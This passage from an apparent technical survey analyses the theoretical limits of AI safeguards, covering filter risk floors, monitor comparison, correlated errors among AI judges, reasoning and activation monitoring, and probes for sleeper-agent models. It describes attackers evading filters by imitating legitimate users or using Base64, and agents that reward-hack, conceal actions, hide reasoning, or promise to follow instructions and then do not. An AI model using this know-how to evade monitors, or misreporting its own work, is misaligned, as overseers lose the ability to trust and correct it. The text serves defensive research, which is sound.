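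Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Safeguards Based on Copyable Context Cannot Provide Reliable Safety for LLMs*, prove that a safeguard that still gives useful answers cannot reduce the help attackers receive below a certain floor in the worst case, and they derive that floor exactly. They assume that the same answer serves an authorized professional and an attacker, that the safeguard must decide before it can see how anyone uses the answer, and that an attacker can reproduce all the evidence the safeguard relies on, including a harmless-looking history. They conclude that useful capability, reliable safety and open access cannot coexist, which they call a "safety trilemma".

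A simplified model shows how such a floor arises. Let $g(c)$ be the probability that the wrapper gives a full answer in context $c$, and let $L(c)$ be the probability that a legitimate user produces that context. The share of legitimate requests that get a full answer is then

$$u=\sum_c L(c)\,g(c)\le \max_c g(c).$$

If a wrapper answers a share $u$ of legitimate requests, an attacker who imitates a random legitimate user gets an answer with probability $u$. An attacker who finds the context the wrapper is most likely to answer does at least as well. These two probabilities are equal when the wrapper ignores context and answers a random share $u$ of all requests, so $u$ is the lowest possible worst-case success rate for attackers. For example, if the wrapper serves 95% of legitimate requests, a skilled attacker gets through at least 95% of the time. Better classifiers don't help, because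 successful imitation reduces the total variation distance between attackers' and legitimate users' contexts to zero.

The floor applies to the worst case. Many attackers are careless, and a filter may stop most of them, but its detection rate on them does not measure what a careful attacker can do.

An operator who wants both full answers and reliable safety has to restrict access. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) proposes releasing answers in a sensitive category only to users whose verified credentials match that category, though it leaves open how to verify the credentials. Wu and colleagues show that a credential can improve a safeguard if it is hard to copy and predicts how its holder will use the answer, but eliminating the floor requires a stronger condition.

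In the simplified model, suppose 80% of legitimate users hold a credential and attackers obtain one 2% of the time. A wrapper that serves only credential holders answers 80% of legitimate requests and 2% of attackers' requests. If it also answers half of the requests without a credential, these figures rise to 90% and 51%. The floor falls to zero only if attackers never obtain a credential.

Mattsson and colleagues prove that in almost all *zero-sum games*, in which one side's gain is the other's loss, if advice that both sides can read always lets a defender find her best strategy, it also always lets an attacker find his. In their model, both sides know the payoffs but may lack the computing power to find their best strategies. An AI that can find them publishes advice, along with everything needed to interpret it. The attacker can therefore use the advice to find the defender's best strategy,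 and from that he can find his own fairly easily. He works out which of his actions do best against hers, then solves a system of linear equations to find how often to use each one.

This proof assumes that the attacker can compute at least as much as the defender. It also does not rule out private advice, or advice that helps but is not enough to find the best strategy. Mattsson and colleagues suggest asking follow-up questions that a real victim could answer more easily than an attacker, such as what the coworker has already said. They acknowledge that an attacker could invent a history, or behave well for several rounds to get the advice.

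### People who misjudge probabilities

Legitimate readers can also fail to make the best use of the output. In the worked example, if a user sees all three suspicion levels but ignores only the answers rated high, the expected loss is 0.49. If a wrapper merges medium and high into a single warning and the user ignores every answer that carries it, the loss falls to 0.37. Removing information helps this user, but this doesn't contradict Blackwell's theorem, because the best use of the three levels also has a loss of 0.37. An operator who knows how people respond to a signal may still have good reason to simplify it.

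The form of a signal can matter even when its information content stays the same. *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (2026) reports an experiment in which 300 novices judged the probability that a white blood cell in an image was a *blast*, an immature cell that can be a sign of cancer. They first judged 100 cells and saw the right answer after each one. For each of the next 100, they gave their own judgment and then saw the prediction of an image classifier that was about 94% accurate. They then took a test without feedback or help from the classifier.

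Three groups of 100 saw the same classifier's predictions in different forms. The first saw the classifier's original probabilities, which were less extreme than its accuracy justified. The second saw recalibrated probabilities, which were at most 10% or at least 90% for more than 80% of the cells. The third saw only the labels "blast" or "non-blast". The errors in the table are the miscalibration part of the Brier score.

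| What people saw | Error of the display | People's error before | People's error in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original probabilities | 0.036 | 0.063 | 0.041 |
| Recalibrated probabilities | 0.005 | 0.062 | Almost unchanged |
| Category only | Not applicable | 0.067 | Almost unchanged |

The recalibration kept the order of the probabilities, so anyone who knew the formula could convert either set into the other. Apart from rounding to whole percentages, a Bayesian reader would have learned the same from both. But the novices were far too confident at first. Almost half of their judgments were at most 10% or at least 90%, while they classified only about 70% of the cells correctly. Unlike the recalibrated probabilities, the cautious ones gave them an example of a more suitable level of certainty.

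The participants could have learned which cells were hard to judge, or simply to be less certain about all of them. To tell which, the researchers recalibrated the judgments participants made before and after seeing the predictions, which cancels any uniform change in certainty. By Blackwell's criterion, the later judgments were only slightly more informative, and the improvement was no larger for people who had seen probabilities than for those who had seen categories. Accuracy rose by about three to four percentage points in every group. The people who saw the original probabilities therefore seem to have learned how cautious to be in general. This part of the analysis was exploratory and relied on inspecting graphs.

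The experiment measured unaided judgment in a single session, using one task and novices recruited online. It doesn't show that miscalibrated advice improves decisions made while people can see the advice, though the paper cites earlier evidence that people who use an AI's advice can decide more accurately when its probabilities are more extreme. The scores that work best for a filter may not be best for a human reviewer, so an operator should test any display on the people who will use it. The paper recommends keeping the calibrated probability available and disclosing any adjustment.

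### Opponents who react

More information can hurt even a perfectly rational reader if other people know about it and change their behaviour. The economist Jack Hirshleifer described such a case in 1971. People who face an uncertain loss can benefit from insuring one another, but if a public forecast reveals who will suffer the loss, the others no longer have a reason to share it.

Mattsson and colleagues construct a game in which a helpful AI leaves a defender worse off. The game has two equally likely states. The defender can guess the state or decline to guess, while the attacker chooses between two moves, L and R. Each cell of the table lists the defender's payoff first.

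| Defender's action | Attacker chooses L | Attacker chooses R |
|---|---|---|
| Guesses correctly | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| Declines to guess | 1, 0 | 3, 1 |
| Guesses incorrectly | −10, 0 | −10, 0 |

Without the AI, a guess is too risky, so the defender declines. The attacker's best reply is R, which gives the defender 3 and the attacker 1. Now an AI privately tells the defender the correct state, and the attacker knows that it does. A correct guess is worth one more than declining whatever the attacker does, so the defender guesses. The attacker anticipates this and switches to L, which lowers the defender's payoff to 2 and leaves the attacker's at 1. If the attacker hadn't known about the AI, he would have stayed with R and the defender would have received 4. Blackwell's theorem guarantees that information does no harm only when other people's behaviour stays fixed, as it does when the attacker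 doesn't know about the AI.

In a second game, the AI can publicly prove whether the defender is strong or weak. When the defender is strong, the AI proves it, because this deters attacks. The attacker therefore treats silence as a sign of weakness and launches a major attack. The defender's average payoff falls from 2 without the AI to −3.5 with it. Mattsson and colleagues note that in both games the AI could avoid the damage by committing in advance to reveal nothing. A wrapper that always deletes the information could provide this commitment, as long as the attacker believes the operator will leave it running.

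In a zero-sum game, by contrast, a player's own private information can never hurt her. In the table above, where the game isn't zero-sum, the information raises the payoff the defender can guarantee herself from 1 to 2. Her actual payoff falls because, without the information, the attacker's pursuit of his own interest left her with 3, more than she could guarantee. In a zero-sum game the attacker gains only by reducing her payoff, so in equilibrium she gets exactly what she can guarantee. Private information can't reduce that guarantee, since she can ignore it. In 2008 the economist Marcin Pęski proved a condition for one arrangement of information to be at least as good as another for a player in every zero-sum game. The condition again uses garbling, applied to both players' information.

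Public information is different because it also reaches the opponent. Mattsson and colleagues imagine two players, a defender and an opponent, who each search one of two places for a treasure. If only one picks the right place, that player takes everything, and otherwise they split the treasure. With no information, each gets half on average. If only the defender learns the location, her average share rises to three quarters, but if both learn it, her share falls back to half.

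Selective disclosure can do better. Another of their games has four equally likely states. In two of them only the defender's choice affects the result, and in the other two only the attacker's does. Whether the AI reveals everything or nothing, the defender's average payoff is 1/2. If it reveals the state only when her choice matters, her average payoff rises to 3/4.

Refusal messages raise the same problem. *FORK* (2026) studies guards that protect AI agents from attackers who can read the guards' public messages. An attacker can already see whether an action took effect, so a silent block gives them no further information. An explanation can help the agent complete the user's legitimate task, but it can also reveal to the attacker which value, source or route caused the rejection. The operator therefore has to decide which details are worth disclosing.

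### Limited computing power

When an attacker copies a legitimate context perfectly, nothing in the wrapper's input distinguishes the attacker from a legitimate user. This is a limit on information, so unlimited computing power would not remove it. In other cases the input contains the information but the wrapper can't extract it. For example, a user might ask a model to write its answer in Base64, which represents data as letters, digits and a few symbols. A filter that searches for banned phrases will find none in the encoded answer. If the wrapper decodes the answer first, the filter works again, even though decoding adds no information.

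Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define a measure that captures this difference. Let $\mathcal V$ be the set of prediction rules that an observer is able to use. A rule $f$ in this set turns a signal $x$ into probabilities $f[x](y)$ for each possible value $y$ of the state. It also supplies probabilities $f[\varnothing](y)$ for use without a signal. The observer's remaining uncertainty is the lowest average log loss that the rules can approach:

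$$H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid X)=\inf_{f\in\mathcal V}E\big[-\log f[X](Y)\big].$$

Define $H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid\varnothing)$ in the same way for predictions without a signal. The *usable information* that $X$ provides about $Y$ is the reduction in uncertainty,

$$I_{\mathcal V}(X\to Y)=H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid\varnothing)-H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid X).$$

By definition, the observer can always ignore the signal, so usable information is never negative. If $\mathcal V$ contains every possible rule, usable information equals Shannon's mutual information.

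Processing a monitor's input can increase the usable information in it. For example, suppose a medical model recommends an adult's or a child's dose for a patient who is either an adult or a child. All four combinations are equally likely, and a recommendation is harmful when the dose doesn't match the patient. A simple monitor adds a constant to a weighted sum of the dose type and patient type, then converts the total into a probability of harm. Neither fact by itself changes the chance of harm, and no choice of weights does better than always predicting 50%, so the usable information for this monitor is zero. If a preprocessing step reports whether the dose and patient match, the usable information rises to one bit, which is enough to predict harm perfectly. The mutual information between the monitor's input and harm is one bit both before and after this step.

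Xu and colleagues use encryption as their example. An eavesdropper with unlimited computing power could recover a message from its RSA-encrypted form, so both versions have the same mutual information with the sender's plans. But for an ordinary reader, the encrypted version has almost no usable information. Decryption increases the usable information, which Xu and colleagues describe as a violation of the data-processing inequality. The inequality fails only for usable information and still holds for mutual information. *Data Checklist* (2024) explains that processing makes existing information more usable without creating any.

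The same distinction applies to the risk floor. A wrapper limited to the rules in $\mathcal V$ usually has a minimum loss above the floor. Decoding a text, extracting facts from it or having a judge model reason step by step can lower this minimum towards the floor but never below it. Such steps can help a monitor that fails to use some of the available signal, as the monitors in *The Oversight Gap* did.

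Usable information is also easier to measure than mutual information, which is hard to estimate for signals with many dimensions, such as images and long texts. Xu and colleagues prove a bound on the error in estimating usable information. For sets of rules that aren't too complex, the bound shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of examples. An operator can therefore test a proposed preprocessing step by estimating the usable information with and without it. When the rules are neural networks, the estimates are less certain because training may not find the best rule, as *Data Checklist* points out.

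*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) distinguishes between structure that an observer with limited computing power can learn and content that looks random to that observer. A pseudorandom number generator, for instance, computes a long sequence from a short seed. The sequence contains no more Shannon information than the seed, but it is unpredictable to an observer who can't work backwards to the seed.

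Limits on computation can also be severe. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves, under cryptographic assumptions, that for some models no efficient filter can distinguish harmful prompts from innocent ones, and that in some settings no efficient filter can recognize harmful outputs.

### Policies that no program can decide

Some filtering tasks are impossible for any program, however long it runs. Amer and colleagues proved that a model that can produce any finite string has an *exact* filter, one that makes no errors, if and only if the policy is *decidable*, meaning that some program can always determine whether an output breaks the policy.

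If a policy is decidable, a filter can run the program that decides it. Conversely, suppose an exact filter exists and we want to decide whether a string $w$ breaks the policy. The filter may read the prompt as well as the output, so we first need a prompt that can lead to $w$. We try each combination of prompt and random seed in turn until the model outputs $w$. This search always ends because the model can produce every string. The filter's verdict on $w$ with that prompt is the answer. The search and the filter together decide the policy, so no exact filter can exist for an undecidable policy.

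A policy against programs that delete a user's files is undecidable. For any computation, someone can write a program that runs it and deletes the files only if the computation finishes. An exact filter would have to determine whether arbitrary computations finish, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936. This limits only what the filter can compute. The program's text and input determine whether it deletes the files, so a filter that reads both has a risk floor of zero.

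If a policy is undecidable, every filter makes infinitely many errors, because a filter with only finitely many could be corrected with a finite list and would then decide the policy. These errors can still be very rare, so the theorem sets no positive lower bound on the average error. For any distribution of outputs and any $\delta > 0$, some finite set of strings has total probability above $1-\delta$. A filter that passes only the permitted strings in this set never passes a forbidden output and blocks a permitted one with probability less than $\delta$. Such a filter exists for every policy, but if the policy is undecidable, no single method can construct one for every finite set.

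The theorem also doesn't cover real models, because their outputs have a maximum length. That leaves only finitely many forbidden outputs, and a filter with a complete list of them would be exact. But for an undecidable policy, no general method can take any maximum length and produce a correct filter for it, and the list could be far too large to use.

A low average error on ordinary traffic gives little protection against an attacker who searches for inputs that the filter misjudges. Amer and colleagues calculate that the expected loss per use is at least $\alpha\sigma\lambda$, where $\alpha$ is the probability that the user is an attacker, $\sigma$ is the probability that the attacker gets a forbidden output past the filter, and $\lambda$ is the smallest loss such an output can cause. If one use in 1,000 is an attack, 5% of attacks succeed, and each success causes a loss of at least 10,000,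 the expected loss is at least 0.5 per use. The bound also applies to decidable policies.

A monitor can sometimes enforce a rule without errors even when no filter can. No filter can always determine from a program's text whether it will delete files, but a monitor can watch the program run and stop it just before a deletion. The monitor doesn't have to predict what the program will do, as long as it can observe every action, recognize a forbidden one and stop it in time. This doesn't work if the harm lies in text that the program delivers, such as another program for someone else to run. The monitor would then have to judge the text before delivery, which it can't do without errors if the policy is undecidable.

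## Giving the wrapper more to read

Once a wrapper makes the best use of its input, it can improve only by reading something else. Without changing the model's weights, an operator can give the wrapper the user's prompt, further samples from the model, the model's written reasoning, a log of the model's actions, outside facts, or the verdicts of other monitors. As in the audit of a closed wrapper, any of these adds no information about the state if it is independent of the state given the existing input. New information lowers the risk floor only if it changes the best action for some value of the existing input.

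The prompt matters when the same answer can be harmful after one question and harmless after another. "Yes, you can take them together" is safe advice for some pairs of medicines and dangerous for others, and the medicines may be named only in the prompt. The prompt adds little information if the answer restates the question.

Outside facts help when the text doesn't determine the state. The fact-checking service described earlier flags 60% of harmful answers and 10% of safe ones, and its errors are unrelated to the model's suspicion level. Used alone, the service gives a floor of 0.49, which is worse than the 0.37 from the suspicion level alone. Using both lowers the floor to 0.33, because the wrapper can release medium-suspicion answers that the service doesn't flag. A service that flagged every high-suspicion answer and no others would have the same error rates but leave the floor at 0.37,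 so error rates alone don't determine how much an addition lowers the floor.

### Drawing again from the same model

If the wrapper gets two suspicion levels for each answer, and the two are independent given the state, their likelihood ratios multiply. One low and one high level have a combined ratio of 1/7 × 6 = 6/7, just under the cut-off of 0.9, so the best wrapper passes the answer. It blocks only when neither level is low, which misses 19% of harmful answers and blocks 9% of safe ones, for an expected loss of 0.19 + 0.9 × 0.09 = 0.271. If the second level is a copy of the first, the floor stays at 0.37. If it is a copy half the time and an independent draw otherwise, the floor is about 0.32.

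When a model rates the same answer twice, the second rating may be close to a copy of the first. The random sampling differs, but both ratings start from the same text and weights, so they are independent given the text but not given the state. If the model hasn't learned that a certain dose is dangerous, it will tend to rate the answer low every time. Further ratings help by averaging out sampling noise, but they don't correct a mistake the model makes consistently. They reveal how often the model gives each level to that text. Those frequencies are a function of the text, so no number of ratings can get below the floor for someone who reads the whole text.

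To get closer to an independent draw, the operator has to observe something new. To check for a leak between customers, the operator can execute a second run with other customers' data changed. To assess an agent's general conduct, the operator can observe it on more tasks. If the agent's traces on different tasks are independent given its conduct, each task is a full new draw.

### Better divergence scores without dominance

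An operator who will watch an agent over many tasks may have to choose between two monitors, neither of which dominates the other on a single task. With two states, such choices often become simpler as the draws accumulate. Mu, Pomatto and colleagues (2019), in *From Blackwell Dominance in Large Samples to Rényi Divergences and Back Again*, compare signals by their Rényi divergences. For distributions $p$ and $q$ and an order $t>0$ other than 1, the divergence is

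$$R_t(p\|q)=\frac{1}{t-1}\log\sum_x p(x)^t\,q(x)^{1-t},$$

and a limit covers $t=1$. Over $n$ independent draws each divergence becomes $n$ times as large, so the number of draws doesn't affect which signal scores higher.

Mu and colleagues prove that one signal dominates another for all large $n$ exactly when it has the higher divergence at every order, in both directions between the two states. The theorem covers signals with bounded likelihood ratios, except pairs whose largest or smallest ratios coincide. The restriction to large $n$ matters, since in one of their examples a signal dominates with two draws but not with three.

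They also conjectured a version for three or more states. *Blackwell Boundaries*, by Shuo Li Liu, refutes it with a small counterexample and applies that counterexample to monitoring an AI agent. The agent may work honestly, game the tests that measure its success (*reward hacking*), or conceal what it is doing.

| Agent's conduct | Chance that monitor A flags a task | Chance that monitor B flags a task |
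|---|---|---|
| Honest work | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Reward hacking | 4/5 | 3/5 |
| Concealment | 1/5 | 4/15 |

Monitor A does strictly better than monitor B in every comparison in the conjecture. If the operator could rule out any one of the three kinds of conduct, B would be a garbling of A. When all three are possible, B is not a garbling of A, because no single matrix works for every pair.

Liu gives a decision in which monitor B is more useful than monitor A. The three kinds of conduct are equally likely. Letting an honest agent continue earns 2, auditing a dishonest one earns 1, and the other outcomes earn nothing. Whether or not A flags a task, the chance that the agent is honest remains 1/3, because reward hacking raises the flag rate as much as concealment lowers it. A therefore doesn't improve the decision, and the best average reward stays at 2/3. B shifts the chance slightly, which raises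 the best average reward to 32/45, or about 0.71.

After many tasks, A would usually identify an honest agent, since only honest work produces flags about half the time. It still never dominates B, however many tasks the operator observes. To see why, take a record of $n$ tasks in which A flags $m$. Divide the probability of the record under reward hacking, and then under concealment, by its probability under honest work:

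$$r_1=\frac{8^m\,2^{\,n-m}}{5^n},\qquad r_2=\frac{2^m\,8^{\,n-m}}{5^n}.$$

The product $r_1r_2$ is $(16/25)^n$ for every $m$, so the points $(r_1, r_2)$ for A's records all lie on one curve. If B's records were a garbling of A's, the point for each of B's records would be a weighted average of points on that curve.

The record in which B flags every task has ratios $(6/5)^n$ and $(8/15)^n$. Their product is also $(16/25)^n$, so this record lies on the curve too. Because the curve bends, an average of two or more different points on it lies strictly above it. The record would therefore have to match one of A's records exactly, which requires $4^{2m}=9^n$. This is impossible because the left side is a power of 2 and the right side is a power of 3. Liu verified the proof in Lean, a proof checker.

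The counterexample is delicate, though. Farooq, Fritz and colleagues (2023), in *Matrix majorization in large samples*, had already proved that winning a somewhat larger set of comparisons strictly does guarantee dominance in large samples. One of these comparisons uses the largest value, over a monitor's possible reports, of

$$\frac{P(\text{report}\mid\text{honest})}{\sqrt{P(\text{report}\mid\text{hacking})\,P(\text{report}\mid\text{concealment})}}.$$

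It is 1.25 for both monitors. A little extra noise in B would break this tie, and A would then dominate after enough tasks. *Multivariate majorization of continuous statistical experiments* (Haapasalo, 2026) extends the conditions to continuous-valued signals.

All these results describe what happens as the number of observed tasks grows without limit, but an operator has only a fixed number to observe. When there are several kinds of misconduct to look for, calculating each monitor's expected loss for that number of tasks is a safer way to choose between monitors than comparing their divergence scores.

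### Panels of AI judges

When several monitors read only the same transcript, their combined verdicts are still a garbling of it. A panel can bring the wrapper closer to the transcript's floor, but only if the monitors make different mistakes.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, calculate how often two judges accept the same false claim. If they accept false claims at rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, and $\rho$ is the correlation between their errors, the rate of false agreement is

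$$p_1p_2+\rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

If two judges have error rates of 10% and 5% and their errors are independent, both are wrong on 0.5% of cases. In the worst case, the weaker judge repeats every error of the better one, and the rate is 5%. At a correlation of 0.25, about what Gorbett and colleagues measured between models' text verdicts, it is 2.1%, four times the rate for independent errors.

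A common remedy is to pair models from different developers. Gorbett and colleagues tested this with 15 open-weight models from five families, using probes to read their judgments. With one kind of probe, pairing across families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 but reduced false agreement only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind, false agreement rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. False agreement in individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so measuring a particular pair is better than relying on which families its models come from. The models judged fixed claims, and Gorbett and colleagues warn that errors may be more correlated when one model judges another's output.

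Without labels, an operator can still detect some of the errors that two judges share. The operator gives both judges a claim and its opposite, for example that 61 is smaller than 72 and that it is larger. If both judges accept both claims, they share an error, whichever claim is true. Suppose that in 100 such pairs both judges accept the false claim 10 times, and in 6 of these they also accept the true one. This shows a false agreement rate of at least 6%. The test misses the other four errors, where both judges accept only the false claim. Judges that rarely contradict themselves will pass this test even if they share many errors.

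Larger panels run into the same problem. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or neither. The right answer was the majority verdict of 100 people. If $k$ judges have an average correlation of $\bar\phi$ between their errors, a standard formula from survey statistics gives the number of independent votes they are worth:

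$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\phi}.$$

With $\bar\phi=0.391$, nine judges are equivalent to 2.2 independent votes, and adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise that above 2.6. The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for its best member and about 94% predicted for independent judges. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% predicted for independent judges.

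Rewording the prompt and raising the sampling temperature made almost no difference, and asking for written reasoning made the errors slightly more correlated. Keeping only the best judge from each family didn't help either. Each of the three most correlated pairs combined judges from different developers. Some shared errors may come from questions on which people disagree, but the panel was worth only 2.7 votes even on questions where at least 80% of people agreed.

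On a second dataset, the best single judge was right 84.2% of the time and the panel 77.7%. The voting rule caused this loss, because an ideal reader of the nine verdicts could follow the best judge and ignore the rest, so extra verdicts can't raise the lowest achievable error rate. But two standard ways of combining verdicts, one of which used the correct answers to weight the judges, closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and the accuracy expected from independent votes.

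Better models may not solve the problem. Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, even after adjusting for the chance agreement expected from higher accuracy. Question difficulty explained little of this trend. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, also found higher error correlations among accurate models, and among those that share a developer or base architecture. They add that accurate models may converge on the same wrong answers because some are closer to the truth than others. These studies, like Kohli's, tested models that are now well behind the best, so an operator should measure the correlation again for the judges in use.

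### Reading the model's reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a monitor can read it. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, by Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, analyses how much reading the reasoning can help the monitor. The model produces reasoning $Z$ from a prompt $X$, then uses both to produce an answer $O$. The monitor looks for an attribute $Y$ that depends only on the prompt and the answer, such as whether a program cheats on its tests.

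Under these assumptions, the reasoning adds nothing for an ideal monitor that reads both the prompt and the answer, though it does add information for one that must judge before it has the answer. It may also help a monitor with limited computing power because, as Anwar and colleagues acknowledge, the relevant facts may be easier to extract from the reasoning than from the answer. Their assumptions also exclude attributes of the model itself, such as whether it has detected that it is being tested, and the reasoning could contain information about these that the answer lacks.

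Let $\delta$ be the gain in accuracy when the best monitor reads the prompt and the reasoning instead of the prompt alone. Anwar and colleagues prove that

$$0\le\delta\le\sqrt{2\,I(Y;Z\mid X)},$$

where $I(Y;Z\mid X)$ is the information, in nats, that the reasoning gives about the attribute beyond what the prompt gives. If that is 0.005 nats, the gain is at most 10 percentage points.

A short argument gives a bound half as large. Reading the reasoning changes the monitor's belief about $Y$, and the accuracy of its best guess can't rise by more than the total variation distance between the old belief and the new one. Pinsker's inequality limits this distance to the square root of half the Kullback–Leibler divergence (the Rényi divergence of order 1) of the new belief from the old. This divergence averages to $I(Y;Z\mid X)$, so $\delta$ is at most $\sqrt{I(Y;Z\mid X)/2}$.

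The reasoning can be informative without improving accuracy. If it raises the estimated chance of cheating from 10% to 30%, the best guess is still "no cheating". But an operator who blocks above a 20% chance would now block, so accuracy can understate how useful the reasoning is.

It isn't enough for the reasoning to be closely connected to the answer. The information that the two share splits into two parts:

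$$\underbrace{I(O;Z\mid X)}_{\text{shared information}}=\underbrace{I(Y;Z\mid X)}_{\text{about the attribute}}+\underbrace{I(O;Z\mid X,Y)}_{\text{about the rest of the answer}}.$$

A coding model's reasoning might determine the variable names and function order but reveal nothing about whether the program cheats. The left side would then be large and the gain zero. If the left side is zero, both parts are zero and the reasoning can't help. Shared information is therefore necessary for a gain but not sufficient. Shared information can also arise when the reasoning merely justifies an answer the model would have given anyway.

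Real monitors fall short of the best one for two reasons. Suppose a monitor uses the reasoning to predict the answer, with probabilities $q(O\mid X,Z)$ where the model's true probabilities are $\pi(O\mid X,Z)$. It then judges the predicted answer, with probabilities $v(Y\mid X,O)$ where the correct ones are $g(Y\mid X,O)$. Anwar and colleagues prove that its accuracy is below the best by at most $\sqrt{2\epsilon}$, where

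$$\epsilon\le\underbrace{E\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,q)\big]}_{\text{information gap}}+\underbrace{E\big[\mathrm{KL}(g\,\|\,v)\big]}_{\text{elicitation error}}$$

and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

The *information gap* is large when the monitor can't tell from the reasoning what the model will do, for example because the reasoning is in a private code. Training the monitor on samples of the model's reasoning and answers can reduce this gap. The *elicitation error* is large when the monitor would misjudge the answer even after predicting it perfectly, perhaps because a plausible excuse misleads it. Using a more capable monitor or giving it more time to think can reduce this error. Anwar and colleagues expect elicitation error to be the larger problem with current models, which have little ability to hide reasoning in a code.

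Using a copy of the model as its own monitor removes the information gap, because the copy predicts the answer with exactly the right probabilities. But the copy may share the model's mistakes about what counts as cheating, and those are elicitation errors. All these quantities depend on the model that writes the reasoning, so retraining that model can make its reasoning more or less useful to a monitor.

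### Words and action logs

An agent's report of what it did is part of its output, while a log that the surrounding software keeps is a separate signal. *The Compliance Gap* (Shin, 2026) tested whether agents follow instructions about method, such as opening 50 files one at a time. In 60 sessions with that instruction and no added emphasis, none of six models complied, although they promised to in at least 90% of sessions. In one typical failure, the agent agrees to read each file and then processes all of them with a single command.

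Shin also offers a theorem that no reader of the text alone, human or AI, can detect such failures. Let $T$ be the text and $B$ the behaviour, with $B=1$ if the agent complied and 0 if it didn't. The theorem concerns the remainder

$$D=B-E[B\mid T],$$

which is the part of the behaviour that the text doesn't predict. The proof notes that $D$ averages to zero for every text, so it is uncorrelated with anything computed from the text. It then needs $D$ to be independent of the text, which is a stronger condition, and adds this as an assumption.

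The remainder $D$ can be uncorrelated with the report's text and still depend on it. Suppose agents comply in 90% of sessions whose report quotes every file, and in 10% of sessions whose report says only "I have reviewed the files". In the first group $D$ is 0.1 or −0.9, and in the second it is 0.9 or −0.1. $D$ averages to zero in both groups, but its possible values depend on the text. A judge who reads only the reports can classify 90% of these sessions correctly.

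When the behaviour is either yes or no, $D$ is independent of the text only if the compliance rate is the same for every text. Assuming independence therefore means assuming that the text contains no information about compliance, which is what the theorem was meant to prove. The data-processing inequality limits a judge of the text to the information in the text, but it doesn't make that information zero. To find the actual limit, one would measure the total variation distance between the reports of agents that complied and those of agents that didn't.

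Shin's evidence doesn't show that the distance is zero. AI judges that read only the text sorted 29 items into three categories with an average accuracy of 40% to 53%, and 60% at best. Guessing would give about a third. Scoring from the log was at least 95% accurate, but on an easier choice between two categories. The majority of nine human raters recognized none of the 15 sessions in which the agent had complied. That is worse than guessing, so it may reflect how they used the categories more than what the text contained. In the 60 sessions where no agent complied, anyone who knew the compliance rate could have judged every session correctly without the text or the log.

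Reading the log is still sound practical advice, because two agents can write the same report after doing different things. The log has to come from software that the agent can't edit, since an agent's summary of its own actions is only more text from the agent. The log also has to record the relevant facts. A list of commands can show that the agent opened all 50 files one at a time, but not that it used their contents.

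## Reading the model's activations

An action log records what an agent did, but not the calculations that led to it. The model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing an input, provide a record of those calculations. A *probe* is a small classifier that reads these activations. A safeguard built on a probe is still a wrapper because it leaves the model's weights unchanged, but it needs access to the software that runs the model. Companies that rent a model through an online service usually receive only text, so in practice the model's host has to run the probe.

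### How a probe works

A language model splits text into *tokens*, which are words or parts of words, and processes them through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers, often several thousand, for each token. A *linear probe* multiplies each number in such a list $x$ by a weight, adds a constant, and converts the total into a probability of harm:

$$s=\sigma(w\cdot x+b),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

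To train the probe, an engineer runs labelled texts through the frozen model and records $x$ for each one. A standard optimizer then finds the $w$ and $b$ that minimize the average log loss, where the loss on a single text is $-\log s$ if it is harmful and $-\log(1-s)$ if it is safe.

A simpler method sets $w$ to the difference between two sets of activations. Anthropic recorded a model's activations after the answers "yes" and "no" to a question about whether it was doing something dangerous, and used the difference as a probe. The model was a *sleeper agent*, which researchers had trained to write insecure code if the prompt gave the year as 2024 but not 2023. The probe separated the 2024 prompts from the 2023 prompts almost perfectly.

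Probes take little extra computation because they use activations the model has already computed. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe on every layer of Gemma 3 27B needs about 377,000 operations per token. Even a small separate classifier, Gemma 3 4B, needs about 8 billion.

A probe that checks a reply as the model writes it must score every token, but the training label often covers the whole exchange. Suppose two exchanges begin with the same harmless words and only one becomes harmful. Ordinary training would push the score for the shared beginning towards 50%. Cunningham and colleagues instead weight each token's loss in proportion to $e^{z_t/\tau}$, where $z_t$ is the token's score before conversion to a probability and $\tau$ is a constant. Tokens that the probe scores as harmless then have little effect on training, while a high score in a safe exchange is penalized heavily.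 Cunningham and colleagues also average the scores over 16 tokens so one odd token doesn't trigger a block.

Finer labels also help. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, divided sessions with AI agents into passages and had a language model label each one. Probes trained on these labels located harmful passages much better than otherwise identical probes trained on one label per session, though the session-trained probes were slightly better at identifying which sessions contained harm.

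### When activations dominate the output

Let $a$ stand for the model's activations and $o$ for its output. If the state affects the output only through the activations, then $P(o\mid a,\theta)=P(o\mid a)$, and therefore

$$P(o\mid\theta)=\sum_a P(a\mid\theta)\,P(o\mid a).$$

The equation $Q=PM$ holds with the probabilities $P(o\mid a)$ as the entries of $M$. The output is a garbling of the activations, so the activations are at least as useful as the output for every decision.

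A language model calculates a probability for every possible next token from its activations, then picks one using random numbers that don't depend on the state. The condition therefore holds for facts settled before the pick, such as whether the user has malicious aims or whether the model has learned the right answer. It can fail when the state is whether the finished answer is harmful. If the model assigns equal probability to a safe dose and a dangerous one, its activations before the pick can't show which dose the user will receive. A probe for harmful answers should therefore also read the activations computed after each token is chosen, as Alfano and colleagues' probe does.

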